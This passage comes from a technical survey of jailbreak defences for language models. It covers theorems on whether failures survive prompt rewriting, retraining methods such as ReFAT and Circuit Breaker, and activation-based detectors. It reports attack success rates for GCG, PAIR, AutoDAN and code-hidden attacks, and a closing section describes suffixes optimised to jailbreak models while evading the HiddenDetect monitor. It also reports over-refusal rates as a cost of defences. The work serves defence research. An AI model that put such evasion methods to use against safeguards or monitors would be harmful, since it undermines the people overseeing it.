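Neither result so far shows that any failure survives the defence, because z scores exactly τ and a failure must score above τ. For example, suppose prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The defence D(x) = min(x, 0.5) is continuous and leaves safe prompts unchanged, but no prompt scores above 0.5 after the defence is applied, so the failure set is empty. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is harmless in practice if replies at the threshold are benign.

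#### When a failure must survive

A third result does guarantee surviving failures, but it needs a further quantity ℓ, the defence-path constant. This is the largest change in harm score per unit of distance between a prompt and its own rewrite. By the triangle inequality,

dist(D(x), x) ≤ dist(D(x), z) + dist(z, x) ≤ (K + 1) · dist(x, z),

so the defence can lower the score of x by at most ℓ(K + 1) · dist(x, z). A prompt therefore still fails if

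f(x) > τ + ℓ(K + 1) · dist(x, z).

Since f starts at τ and rises by at most L per unit of distance from z, some prompt can meet this condition only if

ℓ < L / (K + 1).

A small ℓ means that the defence moves prompts without reducing their harm much. The guarantee therefore covers such defences on a surface where harm rises steeply in some other direction. If the defence moves prompts in the direction where harm falls fastest, ℓ can equal L, and the theorem does not guarantee that any failure survives.

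### Why text and classifiers fall outside the theorem

Real prompts are discrete strings, so they don't form a connected space. Bhatt and colleagues themselves give a counterexample with two prompts, one safe and one failing. A defence that replaces the failing prompt with the safe one meets the other conditions and works perfectly.

Their first reply is that one can always draw a continuous surface through a finite set of measured scores, and the theorem then applies to that surface. But the point z may lie between prompts and correspond to no text an attacker could type.

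The second reply does not assume continuity. Suppose a defence on a finite set of prompts leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every failing prompt safe. If it turns a failing prompt u into a safe prompt s, then both u and s come out as s. This is not much of an obstacle, because replacing every harmful request with the same harmless one is a perfectly good way to refuse. However, later stages of the system then can't tell which users sent an attack, so any logging has to happen before the replacement.

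The theorem doesn't apply to classifiers that reject prompts, because they are not continuous. In the example with numbers from 0 to 1, a defence could leave everything below 0.5 unchanged and send everything else to 0. It would then treat two prompts on either side of 0.5 completely differently, however close they are. Bhatt and colleagues list such classifiers as outside the theorem's scope, along with output filters and changes to the model's training. A perfect classifier would have to place its boundary exactly where the failure set begins, and the theorem doesn't establish whether anyone can build one.

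### Checking the bound on Llama-3-8B

Munshi and colleagues used their grid of indirection and claimed authority to test three defences on Llama-3-8B: a perplexity filter, which looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability; a paraphraser; and a "constitutional" rewriter. They estimated L at 6.75 and K at 21.39 for the filter, 22.95 for the paraphraser and 13.14 for the constitutional rewriter, and reported no violations of the Lipschitz bound.

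No violation was possible except at tiny distances. For the perplexity filter, the bound is

0.5 − 6.75 × 21.39 × distance,

which falls below zero beyond a distance of about 0.0035. Alignment Deviation, the harm score, can't be negative, so every prompt further away satisfies the bound whatever the defence does to it. The cells of the grid are 0.04 wide. Even between the centres of neighbouring cells, the bound says only that the defended score is at least −5.3. For the constitutional rewriter, which has the lowest K, the bound reaches zero at about 0.0056.

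Failures are guaranteed to survive the filter only if ℓ is below 6.75 / 22.39, or about 0.30. The corresponding limits on ℓ are 0.28 for the paraphraser and 0.48 for the constitutional rewriter. Munshi and colleagues don't report ℓ for any of the three. They also use a different condition, which compares ℓ(K + 1) with 0.375, the margin by which every failing cell exceeds the threshold. That margin is a difference between scores, whereas ℓ(K + 1) is a slope, so the comparison is valid only for prompts within a distance of 1 from z. Their condition would also require a much smaller ℓ, below about 0.017 for the filter.

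These defences probably don't meet the theorem's conditions. A filter that blocks prompts above a cut-off is a classifier, and a paraphraser normally rewords safe prompts too. A relaxed version of the theorem allows rewording if it leaves the harm scores of safe prompts unchanged, but whether a paraphraser does this would need checking. A finite estimate of K doesn't establish continuity, because any finite set of measurements produces a finite estimate.

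#### A simulated test

Bhatt and colleagues ran their own check on a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo with 82 filled cells, 66 of them failing. They simulated each defence by moving cells to other positions on the map and looking up the scores there, without rewriting any prompts.

They first tested a defence that does nothing. The theorem correctly identified all 66 cells that would still fail, but with ℓ = 0 its prediction is simply the list of failing cells. They then let the defence move failing cells towards safety by a limited number of steps. The number of cells that still failed was 55 with one step, 29 with three steps, 3 with five steps and 0 with eight steps. In these cases the theorem did not guarantee that any failures would survive, because ℓ was as large as L.

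To get a real prediction from the theorem, the researchers built a defence that moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which harm falls fastest. The theorem predicted that three cells would still fail, and all three did, along with 65 others. This confirms the mathematics, but the defence barely reduces harm, so nobody would choose to use it.

They also estimate that Llama-3-8B meets the condition for some failures to survive a hypothetical defence that moves each failing prompt to the nearest safe one. That defence leaves no failures by design, so either one of the estimates is wrong or the defence breaks one of the theorem's conditions.

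### How many cells the defences removed

The failing share of filled cells, which Munshi and colleagues emphasise, hardly changes under the defences, but the results look quite different when counted in cells. The table converts their percentages into numbers of cells on the 625-cell grid. The last column shows how many of the original 370 failing cells still failed.

| Defence | Filled cells | Failing cells | Failing share of filled cells | Failing share of whole grid | Original failures remaining |
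|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 394 | 370 | 93.9% | 59.2% | – |
| Perplexity filter | 329 | 310 | 94.2% | 49.6% | 283 |
| Paraphraser | 318 | 283 | 89.0% | 45.3% | 259 |
| Constitutional rewriter | 117 | 107 | 91.5% | 17.1% | 101 |

The constitutional rewriter reduced the failing cells from 370 to 107. This seems to conflict with the paper's conclusion that meaningfully shrinking the failure set requires a discontinuous defence that harms usefulness, unless the rewriter is such a defence.

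Most of the cells that stopped failing became blank. With the constitutional rewriter, 269 of the original failing cells no longer fail, but its map has only ten filled safe cells, so at least 259 of the 269 must be blank. A cell could be blank because the rewriter moved prompts elsewhere on the grid, or because the model refused everything in that cell. The paper's settings include an "empty-cell quality threshold" of 0.05. If cells with lower scores count as empty, a firm refusal would leave a blank, and the failing share of filled cells could stay above 90% however well the defence worked.

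A few cells failed only with a defence in place: about 27 with the filter, 24 with the paraphraser and six with the constitutional rewriter. Each defence has only one map, so these may be new failures or just variation between searches. Munshi and colleagues also don't report how the defences affected harmless requests, which matters because a rewriter that garbled every prompt would also remove most of the failures.

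*CodeMimicry* tested a cruder kind of rewriting on attacks hidden in code. A simple program stripped the comments from each prompt before it reached the model. The paper's own attack had succeeded on 90% to 98% of requests to three models, and with the comments removed it succeeded on 20% to 26%. The defence had less effect on an older code attack, CodeChameleon, whose success rate on Llama-3.1-70B fell only from 48% to 40%. The program would also strip the comments from harmless programs.

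### Retraining on known failures

Retraining changes f itself, so the theorem about rewriting doesn't apply. Bhatt and colleagues prove that if retraining changes every score by at most ε, any prompt that scored above τ + ε still fails. To close a region, training has to change scores substantially throughout it, including at prompts outside the training examples.

Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Samvelyan and colleagues' retrained model refused prompts like the old ones, but a new search still found failures. Training on refusals of past-tense requests stopped the past-tense attack but also increased mistaken refusals.

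Retraining a model on a small set of examples may achieve little. *CodeMimicry* fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 500 code attacks, ten for each of 50 harmful requests, and 100 harmless code samples. Attacks on the retrained model then succeeded for 31 of 50 different requests (62%), down from 45 (90%) before retraining.

The training affected requests beyond those it used, but it did not fully stop the one attack it targeted. The 500 examples covered only 50 requests, and more variety might have helped. The experiment doesn't show whether the training affected other code attacks, or whether the model began to refuse harmless code.

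Other training methods varied in how well they defended against the same attack. Circuit Breaker, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing of harmful content, cut the success rate on Llama-3-8B from 90% to 8%. Representation Bending, which also works on activations, cut it to 38%. On DeepSeek-R1-8B, a reasoning model, SafePath was less effective against the code attack than against two attacks written in ordinary prose. It cut the code attack's success rate from 92% to 42%, and the prose attacks' rates from 82% to 8% and from 90% to 4%.

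#### Why ordinary refusal training may not carry over

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) compared how three safety training methods change a model's weights: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning, which trains a model away from unsafe answers. The weight changes affected plain unsafe prompts differently from safe prompts. The stronger a jailbreak was, the more closely their effect on it resembled their effect on a safe prompt. On this account, safety training adds a response to unsafe requests that strong jailbreaks do not trigger.

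One remedy is to train on more varied attacks. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) attribute the limits of adversarial training (training on attacks) partly to the difficulty of defining which attacks are realistic. They propose that most new jailbreaks recombine old tricks. Using a "jailbreak dictionary" of basic skills, they could reconstruct attacks they had held back. Training on many combinations of these skills protected models better against unseen jailbreaks.

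If this account is right, a region may be better described by the skills its prompts use than by the family they belong to. A held-out, "unseen" attack built from familiar skills is new only as a combination, and success against it is little evidence of success against an attack that uses a skill missing from the dictionary.

### Training against internal changes

Developers can also train a model to resist jailbreaks without using attack prompts. If many jailbreaks work by weakening the same internal signal, developers can weaken that signal themselves during training and teach the model to refuse anyway.

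The refusal direction is the direction in activation space whose removal stops a model refusing. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests, using a method called ReFAT. For many of the harmful requests, they subtracted the refusal direction from the model's activations while it learned to write the refusal. They recalculated the direction every four steps because training changes the activations.

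The table compares ReFAT with two alternatives. Plain refusal training used the same requests without the subtraction. R2D2 trains on optimised suffixes, which it keeps updating as the model changes. The last column gives the percentage of harmless but alarming-looking requests that the model answered, and the other figures are attack success rates in per cent. In the "direction removed" column, the attack deletes the refusal direction while the model runs.

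| Model and training | No attack | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human templates | Direction removed | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 | 97.2 |
| Plain refusal training | 4.9 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 50.8 | 96.4 |
| R2D2 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 43.9 | 90.2 |
| ReFAT | 7.6 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 97.6 |
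| Mistral-7B, original | 41.1 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 | 92.4 |
| Plain refusal training | 13.5 | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 | 88.4 |
| R2D2 | 5.6 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 44.6 | 80.0 |
| ReFAT | 5.8 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 | 88.4 |

Plain refusal training made both models refuse direct requests more often but barely changed the success rate of optimised suffixes (GCG). On Mistral, though, it cut the success rate of human-written templates from 73% to 15%. Training can therefore block most of the previously successful attacks from some attack families without including any of their prompts, while blocking almost none from others.

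R2D2 trains a model on one family of attacks, and on Mistral the extra protection mostly applied to attacks made in a similar way. GCG's success rate was 35 points lower than after plain refusal training, and the rate for AutoDAN, which also searches for its text automatically, was 23 points lower. PAIR's rate was only four points lower, and human templates worked slightly better. On Llama, PAIR's success rate fell more than GCG's, but R2D2 also made that model refuse more harmless requests, so some of the improvement may be general caution.

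ReFAT reduced the success rates of GCG and PAIR the most on both models, although its training used neither attack. On a third model, Gemma-7B, it cut GCG's success rate from 61% to 12% and PAIR's from 38% to 9%. These results support the view that attacks from different families share part of their mechanism. Yu and colleagues took successful jailbreaks and reset the signal along the refusal direction to its average for plain harmful requests, which stopped most of the attacks from working. But like Ball and colleagues' steering test, this test had no harmless requests as a control.

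The failures that remain fit the idea of a common part and a specific part. Some suffixes that still beat ReFAT made the model answer in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues suggest that the refusal direction didn't cover such replies because they had calculated it from standard English instructions, and they propose calculating it from more varied text.

ReFAT seems to add few mistaken refusals. Llama answered about as many harmless requests as before, and Mistral answered four fewer in every hundred, the same as after plain refusal training. But the training data included 150 examples from XSTest, the benchmark that also supplied the 100 test requests, so the models had already been trained on similar requests.

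#### Simulating a wider range of attacks

Removing one direction covers only one way a model's internal state can go wrong. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) instead adds controlled disturbances to the activations at chosen layers during fine-tuning. It reports stronger refusals with no loss of general ability.

*Steering Beyond the Support* simulates the internal states that jailbreaks might produce. It starts with the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses and shifts them along directions it discovers without labels or examples of attacks. A second component learns to push these simulated states back towards refusal while leaving harmless states in place. The two steps repeat, so the defence keeps training on new states.

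Attack success rates were mostly below 5% across three models and six attack families. As training went on, the simulated states also covered a growing share of the subspace occupied by real jailbreaks. Measuring this coverage comes closer than measuring success rates to showing whether a defence reaches a failure region. However, all six attack families were well known, and an attack that moves activations outside the simulated range could still succeed.

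#### Tests on held-out families

Researchers can directly measure how far a defence generalises by training it on one family of attacks and testing it on others. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) does this with a defence that learns which of a model's attention heads to strengthen or weaken. The defence rejected 96.6% of attacks on average when trained on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG suffixes together. When trained on only one of these, in the same order, it rejected 96.4%, 98.3% and 97.2%.

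The choice of family made almost no difference, which is hard to explain if each family has a separate mechanism. The averages could still hide one family that does badly. All four versions of the defence refused about 10% to 11% of requests in the over-refusal test, compared with 1.5% to 3% of ordinary harmless requests. A greater readiness to refuse may explain both the high rejection of unfamiliar attacks and the frequent refusal of alarming-looking questions.

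Dang and colleagues' defence, TERM, requires no training. It compares how widely the model spreads its attention while writing with how widely it did so while reading the prompt. When attention stays unusually spread out, TERM weakens or reverses the change that one layer makes to the activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, it blocked an average of 97.0% of attacks from seven families and refused fewer harmless requests than the seven defences it was compared with. TERM doesn't rely on attacks sharing a direction, so its success is compatible with one mechanism or several.

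### Classifiers on unfamiliar attacks

A classifier leaves the model's failure set as it is and blocks access to part of it. If A is the set of prompts that the classifier lets through, the failures that remain are

F_τ ∩ A.

An attack on a model guarded by a classifier has to get past both (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025, *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*). A classifier that reads the model's replies may still catch a disguised prompt if the reply is plainly harmful.

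How much of a new failure region a classifier blocks depends on what it learned to recognise. Wang, Ji and colleagues point out, for example, that perplexity filters mainly catch suffixes that look like gibberish. Against the fluent code attack in *CodeMimicry*, such a filter lowered the average success rate across eight models only from 96% to 93%. Llama Guard, which checked both the prompt and the reply, lowered it to 86%.

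SelfDefend, which asks a general language model to look for harmful intent, lowered the attack success rate to 9%. The checker was GPT-4o, which had itself answered 90% of these attacks. When GPT-4o was both checker and target, 12% of the attacks succeeded. This agrees with Broomfield and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o could often recognise a disguised request once asked to restate it. The code region therefore seems to exist partly because the model doesn't check for harm while completing code, even though it could. The tests don't show how many harmless programs SelfDefend would block.

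#### Standard tests overstate generalisation

Classifiers that read a model's activations often score very well in published tests, but those tests usually draw training and test prompts from the same datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained linear classifiers on activations from four models, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, and tested them on each dataset in turn after leaving it out of training.

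The usual method of mixing all the datasets overstated performance by 8.0 to 16.5 points of AUC. AUC is the chance, in per cent, that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. For individual datasets, accuracy was 1 to 25 points higher when the classifier had trained on other prompts from the same dataset.

The classifiers had partly learned to recognise datasets. A separate classifier could identify the dataset that a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, and between 28% and 44% of the most important features were dataset-specific shortcuts. Four standard remedies, including adversarial training and rebalancing the data, failed to close the gap. Fomin's figures don't directly measure generalisation between attack families, because a new dataset doesn't always contain a new family. But the probes of Kirch and colleagues had the same problem, and often failed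 on an attack they had not been trained on.

#### Learning only what is normal

Zhang and colleagues trained a detector only on harmless prompts, so it could not learn the quirks of particular attacks. For each new prompt, it records how the prompt's nearest neighbours among the harmless ones change from layer to layer, and it flags the prompt if they change in an unusual way.

Across ten attacks on Llama-2-7B, the detector's average AUC was 94%, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. It caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts and 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words. This consistency suggests that all ten attacks disturb the path in a detectable way, though not necessarily in the same way.

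When attacks are rare, even a 5% false-alarm rate means that most flagged prompts are harmless. The tests used equal numbers of harmless prompts and jailbreaks. If one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, the detector would flag about 50 harmless prompts for each attack it caught. A developer could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but attackers could then reach more of the failure region.

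Attackers can also search for failures that a particular detector misses. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier detector, HiddenDetect, which compares activations with a refusal direction at certain layers. They optimised suffixes to jailbreak the model and evade the detector. On Llama-2-7B, 81% of attempts jailbroke the model and 78% did so without detection. On Vicuna-7B, 90% succeeded and almost none were caught. HiddenDetect blocked part of the failure region, but the search found another part that it missed. Zhang and colleagues' own detector still caught 85% of the suffixes optimised to evade it on Vicuna-7B.
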